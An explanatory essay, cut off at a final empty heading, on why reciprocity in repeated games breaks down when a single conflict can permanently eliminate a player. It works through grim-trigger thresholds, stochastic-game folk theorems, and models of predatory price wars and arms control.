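# Why reciprocity breaks down when a single conflict is irreversible

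## What does reciprocity need from the future?

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and a wrong with a penalty. It can keep the peace between purely self-interested parties who have no court or government above them. A firm pays its supplier, and a state leaves its neighbour's border alone, partly because whoever cheats will have to deal with the victim again. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains in detail when the prospect of future dealings is enough to sustain cooperation.

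That account depends on the parties being able to interact again. Some conflicts can permanently destroy a party, leaving it unable to punish or reconcile. This danger may make both sides more careful, or it may give each a reason to strike first. Which happens depends on conditions that the ordinary theory of reciprocity leaves out, so it helps to start with how reciprocity works when nothing irreversible can happen.

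### A single play

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story to explain it to psychologists. A prosecutor offers the same bargain to two accomplices held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

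Without the story, there are two players who each choose to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (confess), and neither knows what the other will do. The political scientist Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these points, listed here for the player who chooses the row:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
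| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, and the same reasoning applies to the other player, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. A promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs if nobody can enforce it.

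The dilemma comes from the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S. Axelrod also requires R to be larger than the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5). Otherwise the players could escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other.

### The same two players again tomorrow

When the two players meet repeatedly, what one does in this round can affect what the other does in the next. The influence of expected later rounds on a present choice is called the *shadow of the future*, after an image of Axelrod's. Its strength depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. The next round may count for less because people prefer their gains sooner, or because it may never take place if a player moves away, dies or goes bankrupt. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so δ can stand for patience or for the chance that the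 game continues. One point in every round, without end, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, that is 10 points, so 3 points in every round are worth 30.

A strategy in such a game is a rule for what to do after any possible history of play. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a computer tournament, and tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. After circulating the results, he held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again. A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever.

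Grim trigger gives the easiest calculation. Against a player who uses it, cooperating in every round is worth

R/(1 − δ).

Defecting brings T once and then P in every later round, because the other player never cooperates again:

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

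At δ = 0.9 a cooperator gets 30 points and a defector 14. At δ = 0.2 the cooperator gets 3.75 and the defector 5.25, so defection is better. A defector gains 2 points today (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every round after that (1 instead of 3). The gain and loss balance at δ = 0.5, where the player can expect exactly one more round on average. Waiting to defect does not help, since the comparison is the same in every round. The threat of continued defection is credible because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by going back to cooperation alone.

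Tit-for-tat punishes defection less severely than grim trigger, so it needs a longer future to sustain cooperation. A player facing it can alternate between defecting, which earns 5 points, and cooperating while the other player retaliates, which earns 0. Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. At δ = 0.6, cooperating throughout is worth 7.5 points, defecting throughout 6.5, and alternating about 7.8, so tit-for-tat would fail to deter a player whom grim trigger would keep cooperating.

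Real relationships seem to roughly follow this pattern. Axelrod quotes Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies deserted him because they thought his prospects were hopeless. He also cites manufacturers close to bankruptcy, whose best customers start finding reasons not to pay. In both cases, the partners expected the weak party to disappear, and that expectation was enough to lower δ. These are anecdotes, not tests, but they suggest that a party can lose the protection of reciprocity before anyone has destroyed it.

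### Possible, not certain

The general result behind these calculations is the *folk theorem*. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) starts from the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this floor is 1 point a round, because a player who always defects never gets less. Roughly, for any pattern of play that gives every player more than the floor on average, if the players care enough about the future, some set of strategies makes it in each player's interest to stick to that pattern.

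The proof relies on a threat that if one player departs from the pattern, the others will hold that player's payoff down to the floor. In the simplest version, they do so forever. But punishing may hurt the punishers too, and they might prefer not to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the players punish for a limited number of rounds and then return to the original pattern, with further punishment for anyone who fails to do their part. For two players, this always works if δ is close enough to 1. With more players, it also requires a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out the punishment.

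The theorem allows a very large number of outcomes, including cooperation in every round. In another, one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4. This is unfair, but 1.5 is better than the floor of 1, so a sufficiently patient victim would accept it rather than face permanent defection. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, because cooperating with someone who never cooperates only loses points. Axelrod accordingly treats a continuing relationship as necessary but not sufficient for cooperation.

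Something else has to get cooperation started, and Axelrod suggests clustering. With δ = 0.9, a few tit-for-tat players in a large population of defectors do better than the defectors if about 5 percent of their meetings are with one another. A lone tit-for-tat player, who has no other cooperators to meet, does worse than the defectors.

### What the reasoning takes for granted

Every calculation so far compares a gain today with a penalty the victim imposes tomorrow, so the victim has to survive. Axelrod's model explicitly assumes that no player can eliminate the other or run away. His best-known case is the trenches of the First World War, where opposing units often avoided doing each other much harm between the big battles. French troops in one quiet sector fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. Individual soldiers could die at any moment, but the case still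 fits the condition because Axelrod treats the battalion as the player, and the opposing battalion would still be there the next morning with its guns.

For reciprocity to work, the victim must survive and still be able to retaliate. Grim trigger deters because the wronged player can always defect in the next round, and doing so always lowers the wrongdoer's payoff by the same 2 points. A state that has lost its army, or a firm that has lost its customers, may continue to exist but be unable to inflict that loss. The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that a game counts as repeated only if its payoffs do not change much from one round to the next. Military budgets meet this condition, since this year's increase leaves a rival with much the same options next year. A surprise attack does not meet it when attacking is easier than defending, because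 the attack changes what the other side can do afterwards. It therefore resembles a game with a single round.

The last assumption is that the relationship can recover. The two strategies differ here, because grim trigger deters defection without any recovery. But if anything goes wrong under grim trigger, both players lose a lot. At δ = 0.9, two players who have fallen into permanent defection can expect 10 points each. If they instead defect for only two rounds and then resume cooperation, they can expect 26.2 each, and the prospect of those two bad rounds is enough to deter a defector whenever δ is above about 0.62. Recovery keeps the losses from retaliation (imposing a cost on a party because of a wrong it did) small enough for players to use it. Even under grim trigger, defection is permanent only because of the players' strategies. Both players are still there, and the rules allow them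 to make peace in round fifty.

### An end on the calendar and an end that a player causes

Reciprocity can fail even when no one is in danger, because everyone knows when the game will end. If both players know that round 100 is the last, nothing they do in it can have later consequences, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99, so cooperating in that round earns no reward, and they defect then too. The same reasoning, known as *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

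Backward induction, which predicts defection from the first round when players know the game's length, describes people's behavior poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the final few rounds. One explanation is that the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational. If a player even slightly suspects that the other is playing tit-for-tat, it can be sensible to cooperate until near the end. Oye doubts that the problem matters much between states, because governments do not generally know which round will be the last.

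A game that ends through a player's own move differs from one with a fixed deadline. If nobody makes the fatal move, the game may go on indefinitely, with δ as close to 1 as one likes, so backward induction has no last round to start from. Yet in any round a player may be able to make a move after which the other can never respond. This means δ depends partly on the players' choices, rather than only on their circumstances as in the standard model, and a high δ no longer guarantees a penalty for a wrong. People's reasons for cooperating despite a fixed deadline do not carry over easily either, because an attacker only has to compare striking now with not striking, rather than reason through a hundred rounds.

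In a note to his book, Axelrod lists games whose ending depends on how the players have behaved among the possibilities that still awaited study. He observes that an unsuccessful player is more likely to die or go bankrupt, so exploiting someone who cannot retaliate may not be worthwhile, for the same reason that one should not kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. This is an argument for restraint, which means leaving a wrong unanswered or answering it with less harm than it caused, but it works only if the other party is worth more alive than gone. Whether folk theorems can allow for the ruin of a player is a separate mathematical question.

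### One-sided elimination and mutual ruin

An *irreversible conflict* is one after which at least one party can never again punish, recover or take part. It puts the game into an *absorbing state*, which the game can never leave. Such conflicts come in two kinds, which have different effects on what self-interested parties do.

In *one-sided elimination*, one party survives and profits. An example is a firm that drives its only competitor out of business and gains a monopoly worth more than the fight cost. The survivor loses any benefits of future cooperation with the victim, but it keeps the spoils and faces no retaliation or other threat from the victim.

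*Mutual ruin* destroys both parties. The obvious candidate is global thermonuclear war, the one exception Oye allows to his rule that states can expect to go on dealing with each other. Neither party survives to collect a prize, so the more a party values its future, the more it has to lose by starting such a war. A party cannot always tell in advance which kind of conflict it would start. A government that plans to destroy all of an enemy's missiles on the ground is counting on one-sided elimination, but if it misses enough of them, the result is mutual ruin.

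## How does one decisive blow turn a repeated game into a single choice?

Grim trigger deters defection because a defector loses 2 points in every later round, but this penalty stops if the victim is gone. The model below extends the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma so that a player who defects against a cooperating partner may also destroy the partner. The model illustrates the mechanism, and its numbers are not estimates of the odds in any real conflict.

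### Adding a chance of elimination

Both players use grim trigger, with the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Let q be the probability that a defection eliminates the other player. If it does, the attacker plays alone from then on and earns M points per round. With probability 1 − q, the victim survives and defects forever, so the attacker earns P per round. For simplicity, the model assumes that only the first, unexpected blow can eliminate a player, because a victim who survives it is on guard from then on. It also assumes that the attacker never risks its own destruction, which rules out threats of mutual ruin.

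In each later round the defector can expect qM + (1 − q)P points, so defecting is worth

T + δ[qM + (1 − q)P]/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is still worth R/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives the condition for cooperation to pay:

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qM + (1 − q)P].

Solving it for the discount factor gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − q(M − P)).

At q = 0 this is the ordinary grim trigger threshold. Now suppose a survivor gets M = 4 alone, which is more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation but less than the 5 from a successful betrayal. The required δ is then 2/(4 − 3q).

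| Chance of elimination (q) | Defector's expected points per later round | Required δ | Total from defecting at δ = 0.9 (cooperating earns 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 23 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | none | 41 |

At q = 1/3, a defector expects to lose 1 point per later round instead of 2, so it takes two further rounds, on average, to cancel the gain from defecting. At q = 2/3, the expected loss is zero, so the defector keeps the full 2-point gain. No level of patience (δ < 1) can sustain cooperation at that q or above. A player with δ = 0.9 stops cooperating once q passes about 0.59.

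When q = 1, the punishment payoff P and the victim's strategy both drop out of the condition. The victim never gets to respond, so it doesn't matter whether it would have played tit-for-tat, grim trigger or something more forgiving. The attacker chooses once between 3 points a round for ever and 5 points followed by 4 points a round for ever. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reaches the same conclusion in a model where two sides contest a prize in every period and the loser of a fight can never challenge the winner again. Threats of later punishment cannot keep the peace there, because the loser cannot carry them out.

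The condition does not include the victim's loss, so the attacker's calculation gives the same result whether the victim loses one round's income or is destroyed. Only what the attacker stands to lose can deter it, and that depends heavily on M.

### How well the survivor lives alone

For cooperation to be possible at any δ below 1, a defector's later rounds must be worse on average than a cooperator's. That requires qM + (1 − q)P to be less than R. If M is greater than P, this means

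q < (R − P)/(M − P).

The required δ for different values of M is as follows:

| Survivor's payoff (M) | q = 1/3 | q = 2/3 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | none |
| 4 | 0.67 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.75 | none | none |

If M = 1, destroying the partner leaves the attacker as well off as permanent punishment would, so q makes no difference. If M is below 1, the attacker would rather be punished permanently than have no partner, so the risk of killing the partner makes cooperation easier to sustain. If M = 2, the threshold is 0.67 even when the attack is certain to kill, the same as tit-for-tat needs in the ordinary game. Cooperation becomes impossible to sustain at any level of patience only when the survivor does at least as well alone as it did in cooperation.

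A decisive blow destroys reciprocity only when the attacker can also manage without the victim. M is low for two countries that depend on trade with each other, because each country's gains come from its partner. It is higher when two countries claim the same province, since the survivor gets the whole province.

Eliminating a rival also ends the expense of arming against it. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, both sides pay for weapons in every period of peace to keep their bargaining position, while a sole survivor takes the whole prize and no longer has to arm. In one of their examples, the prize is 100 points a round and arming costs each side 30. Peace leaves each side with 20 points a round, half the prize minus the arms bill, while the winner of a fight gets five times as much, 100 points, in every later round. Their game differs from the prisoner's dilemma, and an attacker in it can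 lose, so the figures do not carry over directly. But if M were five times R in the present model (15 points against 3), cooperation would become impossible once q reached one in seven.

M is hard to know in advance. An attacker may overestimate what it can take or underestimate how hard it will be to hold, and if there are more than two players, the others may make life harder for the survivor. A mistaken belief that M is high is enough to cause an attack.

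### A hundred quiet rounds

So far q has been the same in every round. In most relationships it is nearly always close to zero but occasionally rises, for instance when one side's forces are out of position or its only supplier has failed.

As long as dangerous rounds are rare, a player with δ = 0.9 and M = 4 cooperates when q is low and strikes when q rises well above 0.59. Until the first dangerous round, this player behaves exactly like one who would never strike. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so after a hundred quiet rounds, because both were certain to cooperate in every one. The record does rule out players too impatient to cooperate even when their partner is sure to survive and punish them, but it provides almost no evidence about what a patient player will do when it can win outright.

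A good record can even make things worse if it leads the other side to lower its guard, which raises q. Double agents, for example, earn trust with accurate reports and can later exploit it with a single false one.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied when to use a resource such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon, given that using it may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret weaknesses in a rival's computers. The best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a threshold. In one of their examples, each year's stakes are the roll of a die, next year's gains count for 0.9 of this year's, and the resource has a 50% chance of surviving each use. If an unused resource is certain to remain usable, its owner should wait for a roll of 4 or higher. The threshold is higher when rare events matter far more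 than typical ones, which Axelrod and Iliev think is true of international affairs.

A rival who is saving a surprise will therefore look peaceful as long as little is at stake. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large. His model explains why past conduct in small matters is poor evidence about conduct in large ones. It does not explain how cooperation arises or collapses, because it takes the stakes as given and looks at only one side's decision. He also noted that treaties can avoid the problem by having two armies withdraw in stages of roughly equal importance, so that breaking the agreement never suddenly becomes worth much more to either side.

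### Why arms control is harder than trade

Political scientists made a large part of this argument without algebra. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that policies that reward everyone when others cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not". Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, similarly argued that states cooperate much more on trade than on arms because a single defection in security may be fatal.

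Lipson thought it misleading to stress anarchy alone, although the lack of a government above states to enforce agreements had been the usual explanation for conflict between them. Trading states have no world government either, and they cooperate extensively. Something else must distinguish security from trade, and it may be how much a state loses when it misplaces its trust. Jervis had described the best situation for cooperation as one in which a state does not suffer greatly if others exploit it but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down. Lipson thought such situations were more common in economic affairs. In the model, these situations have a low q and a low M.

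Suppose a tit-for-tat player meets someone who always defects, with δ = 0.9. In the ordinary game, it earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each round after that, for a total of 9. If it had defected from the start, it would have earned 10, so it lost only 1 point by trusting the wrong partner. If the first betrayal is certain to be fatal, it gets 0 instead of 10.

This also makes cooperation harder to start. The share of meetings that Axelrod's cluster of cooperators must have with one another, about 5 percent in the ordinary game, rises to about 17 percent if a betrayal kills a trusting player one time in three, and to 33 percent if it always does. (Defectors are on guard, so they do not kill each other.)

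Monitoring is another of Lipson's reasons. A government that discovers a hidden trade barrier after a year has lost a year's sales but can still retaliate. It has to discover a decisive weapon before the other side uses it. Lipson describes the difficulty of checking compliance as a recurrent obstacle to security cooperation. Opponents of SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, emphasised this difficulty, and there were no on-site inspections to reassure them. By contrast, the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations made non-tariff barriers more visible to foreign producers, which Lipson considers a major accomplishment.

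Even if each side could count the other's weapons perfectly, the purpose of those weapons would still be uncertain. The Reagan administration said its new land-based missiles were meant to catch up with Soviet forces, while critics saw them as potential first-strike weapons. Lipson noted that as both sides grew more afraid of a pre-emptive attack, cooperation on strategic weapons became harder just when they needed it most.

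He compares two fields but does not estimate q for a trade dispute or an arms race, and the fields differ in many other ways.

### Most disputes are not decisive

One objection is that very few security disputes are decided by a single move. States quarrel over budgets, bases, patrols and borders, and both sides survive almost all of these quarrels. Most of them, like the military budgets in Oye's example, leave each side's options much as they were. Even wars are often slow. McBride and Skaperdas cite an average length of more than seven years for civil wars since the Second World War. If the chance of a decisive blow is 5 percent and M = 4, the required δ rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, so ordinary reciprocity should work about as well as it does in trade.

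Economic events can also be sudden or irreversible. The United States suspended the dollar's convertibility into gold on a single day, August 15, 1971, and a firm that loses a price war may close permanently. The distinction between economic and security conflicts is therefore only a rough guide to where q and M are high.

The reply is right about the typical dispute but less reassuring about the rare one, because a rival's behavior in quiet years is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to win. The reply also rests on the assumption that an indecisive blow leaves the two sides as they were. McBride and Skaperdas argue that winning one fight often brings resources that help to win the next. They report that in earlier work from 2007, their main results still held when a party dropped out only after losing a series of small conflicts.

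Small chances can add up in the present model too. For very patient players, with δ = 0.99 and M = 4, steady cooperation is worth 300 points. If the first blow has a 5 percent chance of eliminating the victim and later blows have none, defecting is worth about 119 points, so nobody would defect. If the attacker instead has the same 5 percent chance in every round of fighting, defecting is worth about 354 points, more than cooperating, even though any single round is unlikely to be decisive.

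In that calculation, the victim has no chance of destroying the attacker. If a victim that survives the first blow also has a 5 percent chance of destroying its opponent in each later round, the value of defecting falls to about 204 points, and cooperation is again a better choice than a long war between equals. Whether reciprocity survives because most conflicts are slow therefore depends on whether the victim can still do as much damage after the first few rounds as it could before them. If the attacker's early gains keep the victim weak, defecting can be the better choice even without a decisive blow.

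## Do the theorems on cooperation hold when a player can be ruined for good?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed grim trigger, and a better strategy might sustain cooperation where grim trigger fails. The folk theorem removes this worry for ordinary repeated games because it allows for every possible strategy. But it assumes that the players face the same choices and payoffs in every round, and these may change when a firm can go bankrupt or a country can lose its army.

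### Games that change as people play them

In a *stochastic game*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the players are in one of several situations, called states. The current state determines the payoffs from each combination of moves. The moves also affect which state comes next, usually with some chance involved. For example, two fleets that share a fishing ground earn more from a day at sea when fish are plentiful, but the more they catch now, the more likely fish are to be scarce later. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state.

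Economists have proved folk theorems for stochastic games too, but the best-known ones assume that the starting state does not matter in the long run. In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995), Dutta assumed that very patient players can achieve the same average payoffs from every state, and that the floor on each player's payoff is the same in every state. In *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (2009), Fudenberg and Yamamoto assumed that the game is *irreducible*, meaning that no single player can prevent the others from eventually reaching any given state. In *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2009), Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues assumed that the equilibrium payoffs of very patient players are the same from every starting state. This is true if the game is irreducible, or if there is one state that the players can always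 get back to, whatever they do.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto mention a model in which a firm gains know-how by making sales and loses it by forgetting. A firm that falls behind can catch up, so a bad year has almost no effect on what a very patient firm earns in total. Other firms can therefore reward or punish it later, much as they would in an ordinary repeated game.

### Why ruin does not fit

In the earlier model, elimination leads to an absorbing state in which the survivor earns 4 points a round. The two players' long-run averages are then 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, depending on who survives, whereas they get 3 each if both are alive and cooperate. Patience can't even out these differences, because no later move brings the lost player back. Renault and Ziliotto (2018) point out in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* that the assumptions of all three folk theorems exclude games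 with several absorbing states that have different equilibrium payoffs.

A folk theorem for stochastic games needs some such assumption. Fudenberg and Yamamoto observe that any one-round game is also the first round of a stochastic game that then moves to an absorbing state. A theorem that covered every stochastic game would therefore imply that patient players could cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better.

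Players can still cooperate in some games where ruin is possible and the three theorems do not apply. In the earlier model, for example, grim trigger could sustain cooperation even when a defection was certain to kill, as long as the survivor was worse off alone than if both had kept cooperating.

*A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) even allows absorbing states. It considers players who can respond to each other more and more quickly while the state keeps changing at the same slow pace. Suppose two firms set prices every day, and about once in five years one of them makes a breakthrough that wins it the whole market for good. If a firm cheats on prices today, its rival can expect about 1,800 days in which to punish it before either firm wins the market. The firms can sustain a wide range of cooperation within the starting state, though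 what they can achieve still depends on which state that is.

This result applies to dangers that build up slowly compared with the players' ability to respond. In Pęski and Wiseman's model, the chance that any single move changes the state shrinks towards zero as the rounds get shorter, so the result does not cover a decisive blow.

Absorbing states can also make cooperation depend on patience in odd ways. In an example by Renault and Ziliotto, first one player and then the other can either pass or take half a point a round for ever, leaving their opponent with nothing. If both pass, the first player earns 1 point a round until they switch together, after which the second earns 1 point a round for ever. If they fail to coordinate, both lose a point a round for ever.

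Neither player will pass for less than half the total value, and they have only 1 point a round to share, so they must switch exactly when the first player has received half. This requires δ^N = 1/2 for some whole number of rounds N. At δ ≈ 0.794 they can switch after three rounds, but at δ = 0.8 no whole number works and the first player takes its half at once. However patient the players become, further increases in δ keep alternating between values that allow cooperation and values that do not. The need for an exact switch is specific to this example, but Renault and Ziliotto also built a more elaborate one in which the set of equilibria still does not converge as patience grows, even if the payoffs change slightly.

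### Patient firms that fight at once

Early work on ruin treated ruining the opponent as the aim of the game. *On Games of Survival* (Milnor and Shapley, 1956) studies two players with limited resources who repeat a zero-sum game until one has nothing left. The solution expresses the value of a player's resources as a chance of survival.

According to Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015), in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints*, *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (Rubinstein and Rosenthal, 1984) describes some of the equilibria between players who do not discount the future and for whom the other's ruin is the best possible outcome and their own the worst. The players are therefore hostile by assumption. In more recent models, firms care only about profit, so a firm wants to ruin a rival only if the rival's absence is worth the cost.

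*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) makes one change to the usual theory of repeated competition by allowing firms to go bankrupt and never return. In the usual theory, patient firms can collude to keep prices high because a firm that undercuts the others suffers for it later. Collusion hurts customers, but it is a form of cooperation among the firms.

Each firm in the model has a financial strength that everyone can see and that moves up and down partly by chance. A run of low profits can bankrupt a firm, especially a weak one. Any firm can start a price war and continue it until either that firm or all its rivals are gone. The last firm left earns the monopoly profit from then on.

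Wiseman assumes that firms sharing the full profits of collusion do not go bankrupt, and that a firm determined to fight can eventually bankrupt its rivals without making its own bankruptcy certain. He also assumes that, as long as no firm goes bankrupt, each will at some point be near its strongest while its rivals are near their weakest.

Let π_M be the monopoly profit per round, π_C the most that n firms can earn together by colluding, and α* the chance of winning a price war that a firm can guarantee itself in its most favourable position. Very patient firms cannot keep colluding if

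α*π_M > π_C/n.

For example, suppose a monopolist would earn 100 a round, two colluding firms would also earn 100 between them, and a firm in its best position wins a price war 70 percent of the time. The condition holds, since 70 is more than 50. A price war has a limited expected length, so a very patient firm hardly cares about the losses during it. A firm that waits for its best moment and then attacks can therefore expect about 70 a round on average. Its rival can expect the same, so continued collusion would have to give each firm at least 70, or 140 in total, but the market yields only 100.

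The stronger firm has a reason to fight now, while it can expect 70 a round. If it leaves its rival alone, their positions will eventually reverse, and the rival can then secure 70, leaving it at most 30. The weaker firm would promise a large share of future profits in return for peace, but once it became strong it would no longer want to pay, and nobody could force it to. Wiseman notes that if firms could commit to future prices, a price war need not break out.

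The theorem applies to every Nash equilibrium, so no system of rewards and punishments avoids this result. If the condition holds for every number of firms from two up to the original number, very patient firms fight until at most one is left. They do so "at once" in the sense that the time it takes has almost no weight in their total payoffs, though it can still be many rounds. At δ = 0.9999, the first hundred rounds account for only about 1 percent of the value of a steady income.

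Wiseman proves a stronger result for firms that sell identical products to customers who always buy from the cheapest. If higher profits make a firm stronger and the chance of bankruptcy in any one round is small, very patient firms charge prices close to zero in nearly every round until only one is left. Here too, cooperation can break down even when the fight is slow, if it eventually removes one side for good.

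A version of the argument also works outside markets. Suppose each player gets chances to end a game, and conditions keep changing so that each player's best moment to end it eventually comes. If the payoffs players could secure by ending the game at their own best moments add up to more than they could ever get in total by continuing, very patient players end it almost immediately. Wiseman suggests that the same reasoning applies to wars between countries whose military strength rises and falls.

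Some firms have behaved this way. From 1824 to 1826, two steamboat lines fought over passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan. At one point the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, charged no fare and added a free dinner. The Exchange Line, which had much less money, collapsed. Around 1900, Southern Bell Telephone put up with persistent losses and rejected a competitor's offer to raise rates together in Lynchburg, Virginia. Wiseman chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so they do not show how common such wars are. He acknowledges that in many more industries, several firms coexist stably.

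### What can keep the firms at peace

Firms have no reason to fight if the survivor would be no better off alone. Wiseman gives the example of two shops at opposite ends of a street, each serving the customers nearest to it. A shop that lost its rival would still do best by charging the same price to the same half of the street. The two shops together earn twice as much as one would alone, so the condition for a price war is not met even if the attacker is certain to win. If two firms together earn only one and a half times the monopoly profit, the condition is met only if the stronger one has a better than 75 percent chance of winning.

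Sometimes a firm cannot get rid of its rivals by bankrupting them. American railroads ran a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee in the 1880s. When a railroad went bankrupt, the courts relieved it of most of its fixed costs and told it to cut prices to win business. Bankrupting a rival would therefore have made it more dangerous, and the standard theory of collusion applies to such cases.

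Wiseman argues that the theorem also requires something like these shifts in fortune. If the firms' positions never changed, the stronger one could take a permanently larger share of the profits without fearing a reversal. When positions do change but firms are less than perfectly patient, a flexible division of profits can sometimes sustain collusion. In one of his examples, collusion fails if the firms always split profits equally but works if whichever is stronger at the time gets 90 percent.

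Impatience can help for a related reason. Suppose a price war means ten rounds without any profit, followed by a 70 percent chance of earning 100 a round forever. Starting the war is better than earning a steady 50 a round only if δ is above about 0.967. For a less patient firm, the ten bad rounds outweigh the possible later gain. But impatience also makes it more tempting to undercut the others for a quick gain, as in any repeated game. Wiseman gives one example in which a higher δ makes collusion possible and another in which it makes collusion impossible.

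Wiseman shows that the possibility of new firms entering a market can hold a cartel together. This is surprising because economists usually expect entrants to break up cartels, and entry probably did cause the collapse of an international vitamin C cartel in the 1990s. Suppose that equally strong firms have equal chances in a price war, and that entering the market costs the equivalent of 30 a round. An entrant facing a single incumbent wins half the time, which is worth about 50 a round, so it enters. If it faces four incumbents who will all fight it, it wins only one time in five, which is worth 20, so it stays out.

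A sole survivor would thus have to fight one newcomer after another, while a cartel can enjoy its profits undisturbed. British shipping cartels around 1900 did cut prices together when new firms entered, especially when the new firms had little money. Wiseman proves only that such a cartel is one possible equilibrium among firms selling identical products. Other equilibria have lower prices.

### A price that only one firm can survive

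Beviá and colleagues use a simpler model with only two firms, in which a firm goes bankrupt as soon as it makes a loss in any round. Neither firm can save profits from one round to the next. Suppose the price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and a unit costs one firm 10 to make and the other 20.

In ordinary competition, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given the other's output (a Cournot equilibrium). The lower-cost firm makes 33.3 units and its rival 23.3, so the price is 43.3. To ruin the rival, the lower-cost firm has to push the price just below 20 by raising total output to just over 80. If the rival does not anticipate this and still makes 23.3 units, the lower-cost firm needs to make about 56.7. It then earns only about 10 per unit, but it makes no loss.

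| | Cheaper firm's output | Price | Cheaper firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 33.3 | 43.3 | 1,111 | 544 |
| Round in which it ruins the rival | 56.7 | just under 20 | about 567 | slightly below 0 |
| Every round after that | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | none |

Leaving the rival alone is at least as good as ruining it if

1,111 ≥ (1 − δ) × 567 + δ × 2,025.

The cheaper firm prefers peaceful competition to ruining its rival only when the discount factor δ is at most about 0.37. Attacking means giving up 544 once to gain 914 in every later round, so the firm does not need much patience to attack. At δ = 0.9, ruining the rival is worth about 18,800 in total, compared with about 11,100 for peaceful competition.

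This undermines grim trigger in a way that the prisoner's dilemma did not. Colluding firms would normally threaten to return to ordinary competition forever if either cheated. Once δ is above 0.37, the firms would not stick to ordinary competition, because the lower-cost firm would use it to ruin the other, so the threat is no longer credible. In a similar example with a threshold of about 0.24, Beviá and colleagues show that at δ = 0.3 the lower-cost firm would also rather attack than keep to any collusive agreement that grim trigger could otherwise support.

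The higher-cost firm can avoid a loss by producing nothing in a round when it knows an attack is coming. So above the threshold, if the firms' behavior depends only on who is still in business, they must vary their output unpredictably in equilibrium. The lower-cost firm sometimes floods the market, and the higher-cost firm sometimes produces too much to survive it. *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, a later summary by Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda of their work, adds that one firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually.

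New entrants offer less protection here than in Wiseman's model. If the cheaper firm had a monopoly for only one round before an identical rival appeared and ordinary competition resumed, ruining the first rival would still be profitable at any δ above about 0.60. The attack costs one round of reduced profit and carries no risk of losing, whereas Wiseman's firms face a long war that either side may win. In *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry*, Rosenthal and Spady (1989) assumed that a new firm immediately replaces each ruined one. They found that attacking is not always attractive, because the new rival may be harder to deal with, and that firms close to ruin are attractive targets because they have little to lose by being aggressive.

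### Outputs at which ruining a rival is suicidal

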